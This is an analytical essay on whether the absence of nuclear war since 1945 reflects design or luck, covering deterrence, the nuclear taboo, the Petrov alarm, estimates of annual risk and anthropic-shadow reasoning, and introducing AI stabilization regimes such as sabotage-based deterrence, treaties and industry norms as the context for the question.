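# What nuclear survival by design or by luck implies for trust in AI stabilization regimes

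## What do design and luck mean in the nuclear record, and what is an AI stabilization regime?

The United States used nuclear weapons against Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and Nagasaki three days later, and no state has used them in war since. The early part of that record shows little about how two nuclear powers behave towards each other, because only the United States had the bomb for the first four years and the Soviet arsenal was small for several more. The engineer Martin Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, starts the era of nuclear deterrence in 1955, when both countries had substantial arsenals, and notes that a slightly different date would not affect his argument. Counting from 1955, the standoff, now with Russia in the Soviet Union's place, has lasted just over seventy years.

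Scholars and former officials disagree about why nuclear weapons have not been used in war since 1945. Some think deliberate arrangements (deterrence, norms, institutions) kept the risk of nuclear war low, a view that may be called the design verdict. Others hold the luck verdict, that the risk was high and the good outcome owed much to things nobody controlled. The dispute now matters for artificial intelligence too, because several proposals for getting safely through the arrival of very powerful AI take nuclear history as their precedent.

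Two former US secretaries of defense disagreed about whether to rely on nuclear weapons indefinitely. James Schlesinger, secretary from 1973 to 1975, told an interviewer in 2009 that the country would need a strong deterrent for decades and, in his judgment, "more or less in perpetuity" (RealClearWorld, *Why We Don't Want a Nuclear-Free World*, 2009). His *2010 Strategic Deterrence Symposium Keynote* called the American deterrent essential for avoiding major war. Robert McNamara, secretary from 1961 to 1968, came to believe that the indefinite combination of human fallibility and nuclear weapons "will destroy nations". He drew this lesson largely from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, telling a Stanford audience that misinformation and misjudgment had distorted the decisions of all three governments (CISAC, 2004).

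The two statements are logically compatible, because Schlesinger spoke about what the United States will need and McNamara about what will happen. Deterrence could be indispensable and still fail one day. The statements come into conflict when we consider the annual risk, which is the probability that a nuclear war starts in a given year. If that probability stays at *p*, the chance of getting through *n* years without a war is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls towards zero as *n* grows for any *p* above zero. Relying on deterrence forever is therefore tolerable only if *p* is tiny. Hellman puts *p* on the order of 1 percent and sides with McNamara.

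### Four explanations

Kenneth Waltz, a political scientist, made the best-known case for deterrence in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981). He argued that wars usually begin because leaders misjudge what a war will cost or who will win it, and that nuclear weapons make such misjudgments difficult because even a reckless leader can see what a few warheads would do to his cities. On this basis, he argued that a slow spread of the weapons to more states might make the world more stable. UNIDIR's *A Limit to Safety* (2023) describes a similar belief among nuclear-armed states, that they take every step needed to prevent a detonation because they know how terrible the consequences would be.

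Nina Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) begins with cases that deterrence explains badly, such as the United States not using nuclear weapons in Vietnam against an opponent that had none. She attributes this restraint to a norm that developed over decades. Leaders came to regard first use as illegitimate, something a civilized state does not do, and they dismissed many options without weighing their military merits.

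Another explanation credits institutions: the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, the arms control agreements, the command procedures that determine who can release a weapon, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most states agreed not to acquire the bomb. Michael Krepon, a historian of arms control, is a leading proponent of this view. Arms Control Wonk's *Why No Mushroom Clouds?* (2019) gives deterrence part of the credit, though less than its advocates claim. It also credits diplomacy and arms control, which were the main channel between the two governments for part of the Cold War.

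These three explanations are compatible, and most defenders of the design verdict draw on more than one. Benoît Pelopidas, a political scientist at Sciences Po in Paris, is the leading author on the fourth explanation, luck. Weiner (2023) contrasts his view with the usual account, in which deterrence "fails safe", meaning that when something goes wrong, cooler heads prevail, technical safeguards work and decision-makers default to not launching. If Pelopidas is right, the accidents and misperceptions that ended without disaster did so by coincidence, and nobody should count them as successes of the system.

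### Mutual assured destruction

The strictest form of deterrence was mutual assured destruction, or MAD, in which each side can destroy the other even after being struck first, so neither strikes. If one state could destroy all of the other's nuclear forces in a surprise attack, it would have what strategists call a first-strike capability, and the attack might look worthwhile. To prevent this, the defender keeps weapons that would survive, in hardened silos, on submarines or on mobile launchers. Deterrence therefore depends on the force that remains after an attack, whatever the size of the original arsenal. The Department of Defense's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War* records McNamara's view that planners must measure the American force under the worst conditions of attack they could reasonably assume, and that it must still be able to destroy its enemies as national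 societies.

The force that survives an attack can be a small fraction of the original. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, cites a Soviet document suggesting that the military expected only about 15 percent of its mobile launchers to survive an American attack, and that it thought those could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Once both sides have such a force, starting a war means what McNamara called "the certainty of suicide to the aggressor" in his 1967 speech *Mutual Deterrence*. Neither side then has a reason to strike first, or much reason to hurry, since a state that trusts that enough of its weapons would survive can wait to see whether an attack is real.

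The argument applies to leaders who knowingly make a choice and want their own society to survive. It offers no protection against a launch that nobody rationally chose. In his 1962 *No Cities* speech, McNamara warned that the irrationality of nuclear war did not guarantee that it would not happen. MAD adds to this danger because retaliation is credible only if the weapons can be fired under terrible conditions, and that requires sensors, alert crews and launch procedures, all of which can fail. Podvig, who thinks the Soviet system was safer than its reputation, concedes that launch procedures exist to enable use, however many safety mechanisms they contain.

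Being confident that one route to nuclear war is closed doesn't show that the others are. In *A Perfect Record*, Rowan quotes a former US Air Force chief of staff who thought the chance of a missile launch without the president's authorization was as close to zero as anything he could imagine. Rowan contrasts him with McNamara and William Perry, a later defense secretary, who both stressed luck. The general may well have been right about unauthorized launches, but a president could still have authorized a launch in response to a false alarm.

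### What Pelopidas means by luck

*Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)* (Pelopidas, 2020) defines a good outcome as lucky when control did not produce it, meaning that it came about independently of the practices of control, in spite of them, or because they failed. Luck in this sense need not be random, so the definition avoids the fair objection that officers and presidents do not act at random. An officer's sound decision can count as nuclear luck if the procedure called for the opposite.

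Other definitions are much wider. Hatfield's *Luck in war* (2013) borrows three categories from the philosopher Thomas Nagel: luck in how events turn out, luck in the circumstances one faces, and luck in the character one has. Under the last of these, even Kennedy's caution over Cuba is good luck. That may be sound moral philosophy, but it makes almost everything lucky, so the word no longer distinguishes survival by luck from survival by design. Pelopidas's definition keeps that distinction because it depends only on whether the arrangements for control produced the outcome. His earlier article, *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017), also challenged the premise of Waltz's argument, that the presence of nuclear weapons automatically frightens leaders into prudence.

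### The Petrov alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. Relations with the United States were very bad. On 1 September Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board (WGBH, *Stanislav Petrov, the Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77*, 2017). The satellite system, in service for less than a year, reported the launch of one American missile, then four more.

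Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, give their best guess at the cause. They think that near the autumn equinox the satellite, a missile field in Montana and the sun nearly lined up, and high clouds over the field reflected sunlight into infrared sensors built to detect the glow of rocket exhaust. The Soviet investigating commission reportedly found that the software had misprocessed the signal in difficult lighting.

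Petrov's crew checked the equipment and found no fault, but the visual picture from the satellite did not confirm any launch. He reported to the next command centre that the alarm was false. According to Podvig, he did so because a surprise attack was improbable, a real one would involve far more than a handful of missiles, and the system was new and its reliability was in doubt.

In the popular version, Petrov's report averted a nuclear war. The Arms Control Association relates, from Petrov's later account, that he refused to pass the alert to Moscow. In Podvig's reconstruction, however, the alarm appears to have gone up the chain automatically, as far as the General Staff, and Petrov's assessment followed. Several command centres stood between him and any decision, and in peacetime the forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. To change that, the political and military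 leadership had to issue a "preliminary command", which opened the communication channels. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, before the leadership could order a launch. On this account, a mistaken Petrov could at worst have helped bring about the preliminary command, an outcome that Chatham House also describes.

Podvig's account offers considerable support for the view that nuclear survival was by design. A Soviet commission in the late 1960s recommended riding out an attack and then retaliating, and the government considered and rejected launch on warning (firing as soon as sensors report an attack). The designers of the command system aimed to make an unauthorized launch about as improbable as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. So the system could absorb a false alarm in one satellite centre, with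 or without Petrov.

Yet the same night fits all three parts of Pelopidas's definition:

- Independently of control, the clouds over Montana fixed the number of phantom missiles. Petrov reasoned from the fact that there were only five, and a larger patch of reflecting cloud might have produced something closer to the massive strike he expected a real war to open with.
- In spite of control, he reached the right answer. The system's designers took pride in leaving the assessment to computers, and the computer's assessment was an attack.
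- Because control had failed before, operators distrusted the system. Podvig himself lists its poor reliability among the factors that reduced the danger.

In a similar incident in the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces an order to go on combat alert. All but one recognized the order as a mistake and ignored it.

A defender of design can answer that the Soviet Union put a trained officer at that desk, with a separate visual picture and a telephone, so that somebody could overrule the machine. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether an officer's judgment belongs to the system of control, and partly about facts. Bruce Blair, an American specialist in nuclear command, believed that Soviet leaders who heard of an attack and had a couple of minutes to decide would have chosen to retaliate. The encyclopedia entry *Stanislav Petrov*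 presents his view alongside Podvig's. Podvig's view is better supported because it rests on how the command system worked, while Blair's is a prediction about how frightened men would act. But the Soviet record consists mostly of memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, and in a post for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022) Podvig acknowledged that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm.

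### Three questions inside one word

People who argue over whether the world was lucky are usually arguing about how high the risk was, what held it down, and whether the same cause would operate again. The design verdict and the luck verdict each answer the first two questions together, but the answer to one doesn't settle the other. Good institutions might have cut a terrible risk to a serious one, in which case they deserve much of the credit even though the world was still in danger every year. The risk might also have been low for reasons that nobody arranged.

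The Petrov alarm shows how a safeguard can come from both design and circumstance. If Podvig is right that the danger that night was small, the cause was mainly the Soviet decision to absorb an attack before replying, which looks like design. But that decision rested partly on American missiles of the 1970s being too inaccurate to disarm the Soviet Union. It was also partly an adaptation to a weakness, since geography gave Soviet radars too little warning time for a true launch on warning.

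Even in the nuclear case, we can't be sure the same cause would operate again. Russia's published 2020 doctrine reserves the right to use nuclear weapons on receiving reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way, and a 2024 revision extends this to a massive launch of air and space weapons. Podvig suspects that the old procedures survive despite the new wording, because the reasons for them have not changed. If he is wrong, a future officer in Petrov's position would have fewer safeguards to back him up.

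### AI stabilization regimes

An AI stabilization regime is a deliberate arrangement among states or firms meant to keep the world safe during the development of very powerful AI, including superintelligence, which would far exceed humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Proposals come in three main kinds. Under sabotage-based deterrence, states deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to disable its projects. The best-known version is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under a treaty with inspection, states accept limits on what they build and let inspectors check that they comply. Under industry norms, AI developers hold one another to shared practices, such as outside testing before release, with little or no legal compulsion.

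Each kind of AI stabilization regime corresponds to an explanation of nuclear survival: deterrence for sabotage, institutions for treaties, and something like Tannenwald's taboo for industry norms. How far the nuclear record applies to each depends on transfer, the degree to which a cause that worked in the nuclear case would also work in an AI regime. A resemblance between the two arrangements is not enough for a high degree of transfer. If Soviet leaders showed restraint in 1983 because their nuclear forces could survive an attack, which allowed them to wait, an AI regime has the same protection only if its members can also safely wait when they receive an alarming report about a rival.

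## How high was the yearly risk of nuclear war?

Seventy-one years passed between 1955 and 2026 without a nuclear war. The table uses the survival formula, (1 − *p*)^*n*, to show how likely that was for five values of the annual risk *p*. It also shows the chance that a child born today would see at least one nuclear war in an 85-year life.

| Annual risk | Chance of 71 quiet years | Chance of a war in the next 85 years |
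|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 8% |
| 0.3% | 81% | 23% |
| 1% | 49% | 57% |
| 3% | 12% | 92% |
| 10% | 0.06% | over 99.9% |

The absence of nuclear war since 1955 is strong evidence against a yearly risk of 10 percent, because the chance of avoiding war for that long at that rate is only about 1 in 1,800. The same record is much weaker evidence for 0.1 percent over 1 percent. Someone who thought those two rates equally likely in 1955 should now favour the lower one by only about two to one.

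The usual 95 percent upper bound for a record with no failures is the yearly risk *p* at which that record would have had a 5 percent chance of occurring. Setting (1 − *p*)^71 equal to 0.05 gives a *p* of about 4 percent. Anyone who proposes a higher rate has to accept that the last seven decades were a one-in-twenty fluke or something rarer, which someone who firmly believes we survived by luck may be willing to do. The bound does not mean that the true rate is probably close to 4 percent. The record also gives no lower bound, because a risk of zero fits it perfectly.

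Getting a single estimate out of the record takes a further assumption. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace treated every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the evidence came in. On that assumption, the chance of a war in the next year, after *n* years without one, is 1/(*n* + 2). For 71 years this is 1/73, or about 1.4 percent. Laplace's rule is convenient, but its starting point is hard to believe here, because it implies an even chance of nuclear war in the very first year. A common alternative, the Jeffreys prior, puts more of the initial weight near 0 and 1 and yields 0.7 percent from the same record. The factor of two between the answers has nothing to do with nuclear weapons. (Both also take the quiet record at face value, leaving aside selection effects.)

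### Hellman's 2008 estimate

Hellman learns more from the same years by looking at how close some of them came to nuclear war. He compares each year to a coin toss in which heads means war and tails means no war. We can learn more about the chance of heads from a coin that teetered on its edge before landing tails, as he thinks it did in 1962, than from the mere fact of 66 tails in a row by 2021, when he wrote. Probabilistic risk assessment quantifies this idea by multiplying the chances of the steps that lead to a catastrophe. Engineers use it for reactors and spacecraft, where disasters are rare but partial failures are common enough to count. Hellman's example is the Concorde, whose tires often burst before a burst tire brought down an aircraft.

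In 2008 Hellman reported that he had searched for a study of how often nuclear deterrence should fail, found none, and made a preliminary estimate himself. Hellman's course handout *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012) explains the method. To keep the work manageable he considered only one route to war, a crisis over Cuba, and broke it into four steps:

1. Something happens that could set off a major crisis. He counted three such events in the fifty years from 1960: the American missiles in Turkey, President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and the American missile defence system planned for Eastern Europe. Three in fifty years is 6 percent a year.
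2. The event grows into a major crisis. One of the three did, so he used one third, which makes 2 percent a year.
3. The crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon. History offers no frequency for this, so he relied on the odds that participants in the 1962 crisis had given and settled on 10 to 50 percent. The result is 0.2 to 1 percent a year.
4. The first use leads to full-scale war. He again took 10 to 50 percent, which gives 0.02 to 0.5 percent a year.

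The number of initiating events does not affect Hellman's estimate of how often crises occur, because it cancels out. Three events in fifty years, multiplied by one crisis per three events, gives one crisis in fifty years, and two or ten initiating events would give the same result. Excluding the Reagan episode as far-fetched would therefore not change the estimate. By 2021 Hellman had merged the first two steps, because fewer parameters leave less room for error and unconscious bias. The risk estimate then depends on one observed crisis and a judgment about how dangerous it was.

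The published figures for that judgment differ. In his 2021 chapter, Hellman recalls that in 2008 he put the chance of a major crisis leading to nuclear use at 1 to 50 percent, but the handout gives 10 to 50 percent. The handout's range fits his 2008 estimate for full-scale war, which had a lower bound of 0.02 percent a year. That is 2 percent times 10 percent times 10 percent, and using 1 percent for the chance of nuclear use would have given 0.002 percent. The 1 percent figure probably came from the participants' own odds, which according to the handout ranged from 1 to 50 percent before Hellman discarded the most optimistic ones.

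Hellman calls his result a lower bound because it omits every route to war except Cuba. Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds*, considers three pathways, only one of which is a crisis that leads directly to nuclear war. Hellman's calculation would exclude the Petrov alarm and any war between India and Pakistan, who have fought four times since 1947. But if Hellman overestimated the danger of 1962, that error could outweigh everything he left out, and his result would not be a lower bound.

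Even the bottom of the range alarmed him. Designers of a modern nuclear power plant aim for a catastrophic failure rate below 0.0001 percent a year, so by his estimate deterrence is as risky for each of us as living among 200 to 5,000 such plants. *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009) reports that he and a group of defence experts, Nobel laureates and Stanford professors were calling for an in-depth analysis of the risk. Congress eventually ordered a study from the National Academies.

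James Scouras, a former chief scientist at a Pentagon threat-reduction office who served on that study's committee, doubts that the engineers' method transfers well to nuclear war. In *Reflections*, he notes that it has succeeded mainly with engineered systems and is far less mature where people adapt and nobody can list their possible decisions in advance. The Department of Homeland Security tried an elaborate version for bioterrorism, which a National Academy of Sciences report criticized as fundamentally flawed.

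Hellman concedes part of this, writing that a cooling pump either works or has failed, while a crisis can be dangerous to any degree. His inputs can also be rough, as in his example of the 1999 standoff at Pristina airport in Kosovo, where a British general refused an American superior's order because he feared it would lead to combat with Russian troops. Hellman suggests 50 percent as a first estimate of the chance that another officer in the British general's place would have obeyed, since one of the two generals thought the risk worth taking. He presents this as a starting point, and it would certainly need further analysis. Scouras still sees value in the exercise, because writing out the paths to war shows experts where they disagree, even if nobody trusts the final number.

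### The argument for 1 percent

Hellman later switched to a simpler argument that estimates the risk only to the nearest power of ten. Hellman (2020), in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, credits Scouras with persuading him that this was more appropriate for a first estimate. He argues that 10 percent a year is almost surely too high, because the chance of surviving sixty years at that rate is less than one in 500. He also thinks 0.1 percent is too low, because the world could then continue its present policies for about a thousand years before a nuclear war became likely. His 2021 chapter adds that one major crisis in sixty-six years implies about fifteen in a thousand years, and he thinks at least one of fifteen crises like Cuba would probably end in nuclear war. That leaves 1 percent, by which he means anything from about 0.3 to 3 percent.

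The argument for the upper bound is sound, and the 95 percent bound is slightly tighter than Hellman's 10 percent. Hellman adds that 10 percent might have to be reconsidered if McNamara was right that the world was lucky. The arithmetic allows a higher risk, but survival would then have required extreme luck.

The lower half depends almost entirely on how dangerous a single crisis is. One crisis in sixty-six years is a rate of about 1.5 percent a year. At that rate, for crises of this kind to produce an annual risk of 0.1 percent, each would need about a 6.6 percent (one in fifteen) chance of ending in nuclear war. Hellman's floor holds if the true chance is at least that high, or if other routes to war make up the difference.

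The 1.5 percent estimate is uncertain because it comes from a single event. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, one crisis in sixty-six years is consistent with a true rate as high as one every twelve years or as low as one every 2,600. Ruling out 0.1 and 10 percent still leaves a wide range. One percent is the round number in the middle of that range, but that doesn't make it the most likely value.

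### How dangerous was 1962?

The people who managed the Cuban missile crisis disagreed about the odds of war by a factor of more than thirty. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (Scouras 2019) collects their estimates. Not long after the crisis, President Kennedy told his adviser Theodore Sorensen that he had put the chance of war between one in three and even. Twenty-six years after the crisis, McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, put it at up to one in 100. Two other participants gave no number but also disagreed sharply. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara remembered fearing he would not live to see another Saturday night, while Treasury Secretary Douglas Dillon said he and others had seen no real risk of a nuclear exchange.

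With one such crisis every sixty-six years, Bundy's odds of one in 100 give an annual risk of about 0.015 percent. At those odds, the chance of getting through a thousand years and fifteen crises without war would be 86 percent, so if Bundy was right, Hellman's lower bound does not hold. Kennedy's odds give an annual risk of 0.5 to 0.8 percent and would make surviving fifteen such crises extremely unlikely. Most of the dispute about whether the yearly risk is near 0.01 percent or near 1 percent is therefore about how dangerous the Cuban missile crisis was.

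Kennedy's figure may not be for nuclear war. He spoke of war, and Hellman acknowledges in his handout that the participants' statements could refer to conventional fighting, a first nuclear shot, or the destruction of both countries. Hellman thinks Kennedy probably meant the destruction of both countries, because he told the families of White House staff to leave Washington or stay near a telephone. If Kennedy meant any war with the Soviet Union, and half of such wars would have become nuclear, his odds imply a nuclear war risk of only 0.25 to 0.4 percent a year.

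A submarine incident on 27 October 1962 bears on these odds. American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Scouras, 2021), the captain, Valentin Savitsky, reportedly ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo for launch. Soviet procedure required three senior officers to consent, and one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him into surfacing. The story became public only in 2002, and the details of what happened on board come largely from one crew member's recollection.

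Hellman thinks it is not unreasonable to put the chance that the submarine would have fired at around 25 percent. He reasons that one of the two officers involved wanted to use the weapon, which might suggest 50 percent, but that firing required three consents, which suggests a lower figure. If 25 percent is right, the torpedo alone would raise the chance of nuclear *use* in 1962 far above Bundy's one in 100. The chance of a major nuclear war would reach the one in fifteen that Hellman needs only if a single torpedo fired at sea had more than about a one in four chance of leading to one. His 2008 range for that kind of escalation, 10 to 50 percent, includes values above and below this threshold.

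The Soviet Union also had battlefield nuclear weapons on Cuba for use against an invasion. Kennedy's advisers gave this possibility little thought, although nearly all of them at first favoured air strikes followed by an invasion. McNamara later said that the invading troops would almost surely have met nuclear fire. His claim is open to doubt, because the Kremlin's instructions to its commander on the island, General Issa Pliyev, barred him from using any nuclear weapon. A draft order that would have allowed him to use the battlefield weapons lacked the defence minister's signature. Hellman replies that Pliyev almost surely had the physical ability to fire them, and that soldiers facing defeat might not have waited for permission. There is a good precedent for this, since Pliyev's deputies shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance plane during the crisis without the authorization their orders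 required.

These weapons raise the chance that an invasion would have turned nuclear, but they don't affect how likely Kennedy was to order one. The evidence on whether he would have is mixed. He had a speech ready announcing that air strikes had already taken place, and US military readiness for an invasion peaked in mid-November, more than two weeks after the public thought the crisis was over. Yet when a missile site shot down the U-2, he held back from attacking it, although he and his advisers had agreed days earlier to respond that way.

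Scouras argues that neither Kennedy nor Bundy knew about the torpedo, but each could have allowed for such surprises when he chose his odds, so nobody can say whether full knowledge would have raised or lowered either estimate. This is a fair warning against simply adding the newly discovered dangers to the old estimates, but it supports Bundy's estimate less well than Kennedy's. An estimate of one in three leaves plenty of room for unknown hazards, while an estimate of one in 100 has to cover the submarine, the invasion, the stray aircraft and everything else combined. Bundy's figure is hard to defend today as the odds of at least one nuclear weapon going off, though it remains arguable as the odds of a full-scale war.

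### What surveys of experts add

Asking experts directly does not narrow the range much. In 2005, Senator Richard Lugar's office asked specialists for the probability of an attack involving a nuclear explosion somewhere in the world within ten years. The 79 answers that Scouras reproduces range from 0 to 100 percent. The most common answer, given by 18 respondents, was 1 to 9 percent, or roughly 0.1 to 0.9 percent a year. A second cluster at 50 to 59 percent implies about 7 percent a year or more. Because the question covered terrorist attacks as well as wars, both figures should, if anything, be higher than the annual risk of nuclear war as Hellman defines it.

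The decade in question ended in 2015 without a nuclear attack. This refutes only the respondents who had answered 100 percent, but the survival formula can provide some evidence against other high estimates. In 2007, for example, the physicist Richard Garwin put the risk of a nuclear terrorist attack on an American or European city at 20 percent a year. At that rate, the nineteen years that then passed without such an attack had about a 1.4 percent chance of happening. Garwin may have been right about the dangers in 2007 and wrong to expect them to persist. But his estimate illustrates that deep knowledge of nuclear weapons does not by itself make someone good at estimating the yearly risk of their use.

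The survey also recorded no reasoning or uncertainty, and it asked each person about the whole problem, although hardly anyone is expert in every part of it. Scouras also noticed that individual estimates of nuclear risk tend to cluster at 1 percent and 50 percent, which suggests to him that human intuition is coarse on this question. This weakens one argument Hellman gives for his own estimate. Over ten years, Hellman informally asked about a thousand people, and the vast majority agreed that 10 percent a year seemed too high and 0.1 percent too low. If people are drawn to 1 percent whatever the facts, their agreement is weak evidence for his estimate.

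In *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, Kwong, Bartoux and Acton (2025) still think forecasting, which they define as estimating the probability of specified events, can help people understand and manage escalation. It is probably most useful for smaller questions. Forecasters who predict whether particular border clashes will draw in regular troops can learn from many mistakes, which nobody can do with nuclear war.

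Together, the methods make an annual risk above about 4 percent hard to believe, but they don't establish a lower bound. Calculations based on the Cuban missile crisis that use odds close to Kennedy's give a risk of a few tenths of a percent to 1 percent. The risk reaches 1 percent or more only if his upper figure is right or other routes to war added substantially to it. If Podvig is right about how the Soviet command system handled warnings, Soviet false alarms added rather little. The risk was well below 0.1 percent only if Bundy's odds were about right and the other routes added almost nothing.

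### Can one rate stand for seventy years?

All these calculations use a constant *p*, though nobody thinks the danger was constant. Scouras regards projections of nuclear risk over a decade or more as inherently suspect because the world changes too fast. He also thinks that arguments that compound a yearly risk until catastrophe becomes inevitable rely on the improbable assumption that the risk will never decline.

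Hellman had defended the assumption of a constant rate a year earlier. He agrees that the risk varied greatly in the past, and estimates that the worst month of the Cuban crisis accounted for more than 10 percent of the total risk over sixty-six years. But nobody can predict when the next dangerous period will come, so he considers a constant rate reasonable for forecasting, and perhaps the only possible model.

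Assuming a constant rate does little harm when describing the past, because the upper bound of 4 percent still applies to the average of the yearly risks. But it can hide how unevenly the risk was spread across the years. At a steady 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one nuclear war in sixty-six years is just under half. Kennedy's upper estimate for the 1962 crisis alone was about the same. If he was right and meant nuclear war, the era could have averaged 1 percent a year even though nearly every year in it was safe.

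Scouras's mathematical argument about the future is stronger than McNamara's. Suppose the annual risk starts at 1 percent and falls by 2 percent of its value every year. The yearly risks then never add up to more than about 50 percentage points, and the chance of never having a nuclear war is about 61 percent. If the risk falls by 5 percent of its value each year, that chance rises to 82 percent. McNamara's prediction therefore holds only if the risk stays above zero and does not fall too quickly. The same condition would apply to any AI regime meant to last for decades.

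Whether the nuclear risk is falling is much harder to establish. In 2021 Scouras wrote that the risk of nuclear war with Russia had clearly receded since the Cold War, although he warned that Russia had re-emerged as a serious nuclear threat. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine the following February. By October, Hellman (2022), in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, had compared the situation to a game of Russian roulette that the world used to play once every fifteen years and was now playing once a year. With a six-chamber revolver, the yearly risk rises from about 1.2 percent to 17 percent.

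Hellman's new figure departs from his constant rate, but it also supports his reason for using one, because a long-range projection of declining risk would have missed a change like the invasion. The new figure may have been too high. At 17 percent a year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for the next three years was 58 percent, so the fact that none occurred is only slight evidence against his estimate.

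## Does survivorship make the record look safer than it was?

The calculations so far treat the years without a nuclear war as a fair sample of what could have happened. Survivorship bias, the error of judging by the cases that survived while overlooking the failures, could make the sample unfair in several ways. A nuclear war might have left nobody to look back on it. Scholars of nuclear deterrence have picked a security system that lasted, while older systems collapsed. Governments have also kept secret some near misses, events that moved towards catastrophe but stopped short of it.

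### Catastrophes that leave no observers

If a giant asteroid had sterilized the Earth a million years ago, no geologist would be here to find the crater. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued that catastrophes that leave no observers are missing from any record an observer can have. They called this effect the anthropic shadow and concluded that anyone who estimates such risks from past frequencies will systematically set them too low.

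Ćirković and colleagues' simplest model has one possible catastrophe, which happens with probability *P* and which humanity survives with probability *Q*. The catastrophe happened in a share *PQ*/(1 − *P* + *PQ*) of the histories that still contain humans. With *P* at 50 percent and *Q* at 10 percent, that share is one in eleven, so the true probability is 5.5 times what survivors would estimate from their history. This ratio grows without limit as *Q* falls towards zero. They therefore advise having no confidence in historical estimates of the probability of events that would certainly extinguish humanity.

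Their paper is mainly about asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars, though it lists global nuclear war among the threats to human existence. Others, some as recently as 2025, have applied a stronger form of the idea to the Cold War, arguing that survival tells us essentially nothing about the danger. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* criticizes this argument but first sets it out: even if humanity had blown itself up in the 1960s in 99 percent of possible worlds, you would still have been born in one where it hadn't.

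If people are discussing the Cold War, humanity must have survived it, however dangerous it was, but survival is still evidence that it was safe. In *Anthropics made easy?*, Armstrong uses Bayes's theorem to explain why. The probability that the Cold War was safe, given that we survived, is the prior probability of safety multiplied by P(survival | safe)/P(survival). Survival is more likely in a safe Cold War than on average, so this fraction is greater than 1 and survival raises the probability of safety. Five of the seven people whom Armstrong asked at or around an effective altruism conference got this wrong.

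### Thomas's case against the shadow

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the Oxford philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) applies the objection to the original model. He holds that what we should believe depends on the evidence we have, not on whether we could easily have had different evidence. He imagines a Martian, whose existence never depended on events on Earth, studying the Earth's geological record. She would take a long history without a fatal eruption as a sign that eruptions are rare or absent. A human with the same record knows everything relevant that she knows, and the only difference is that the human also knows "I am the one on Earth". Thomas sees no reason why that should change the estimate.

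A small calculation shows what happened to the factor of 5.5. Suppose humanity's record covers eleven periods and contains one supereruption, which people survived, and suppose each supereruption had a 10 percent chance of leaving survivors. Compare two possible true rates, one eruption in every two periods and one in every eleven:

- If we take survival for granted, the record fits the high rate about 3.9 times better, because survivors of a violent planet will usually find that it was unusually quiet.
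- Surviving all eleven periods was itself about 280 times more likely at the low rate.
- Together, the evidence favours the low rate by about 72 to 1. A record of one head in eleven coin tosses would favour it by the same amount.

Ćirković and colleagues in effect kept the 3.9 and left out the 280. Thomas calls this a form of base-rate neglect, the mistake a doctor makes when interpreting a test result without considering how common the disease is. He finds the same omission in a 2019 paper on natural extinction risk by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall. They worried that if intelligent observers take a long time to develop, our species' 200,000-year survival might be weak evidence of how often such species die out. Thomas replies that we learned of this survival from fossils and geology, as we might learn any other fact, and that it remains good evidence of a low extinction rate.

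The anthropic shadow seems plausible because the way we collect evidence can sometimes make it uninformative. Someone who fishes with a net that has six-inch holes learns nothing about small fish from catching only large ones. But Thomas points out that this depends on why the net has holes that size. If somebody designed it to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is evidence that there are no small fish. Our survival to 2026 is similarly evidence of a safer world, because we would have been less likely to survive this long in a more dangerous one.

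### Nuclear war would leave witnesses

Even someone who rejects Thomas's argument should doubt that the anthropic shadow hides much nuclear risk. *Anthropic Arguments and MAD* (2013) observes that the full shadow argument requires that a failure of mutual assured destruction would have killed everyone. Most scenarios leave many survivors, who could see that a war had happened. The size of the distortion then depends on how today's population compares with what it would have been after a war, allowing for any recovery since.

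To put numbers on this, let *P* be the total probability of nuclear war so far and *s* the fraction of today's observers who would exist if it had happened. If we pool observers from all the histories that were possible, the chance that one of them sees no war is

(1 − *P*)/(1 − *P* + *sP*).

This is the complement of the formula in *Anthropic Shadow*, except that *s* is a share of observers, whereas *Q* in that paper is the chance that humanity survives at all. The table compares total risks of 50 percent and 5 percent over 71 years, or about 1 percent and 0.07 percent a year. The last column gives the 95 percent upper bound on the annual risk.

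| Observers left after a war (*s*) | Sees no war if *P* = 50% | Sees no war if *P* = 5% | Evidence for the lower risk | Upper bound on annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 95% | 1.9 to 1 | 4% |
| 50% | 67% | 97% | 1.5 to 1 | 5% |
| 5% | 95% | 99.7% | 1.05 to 1 | 8% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% | none | none |

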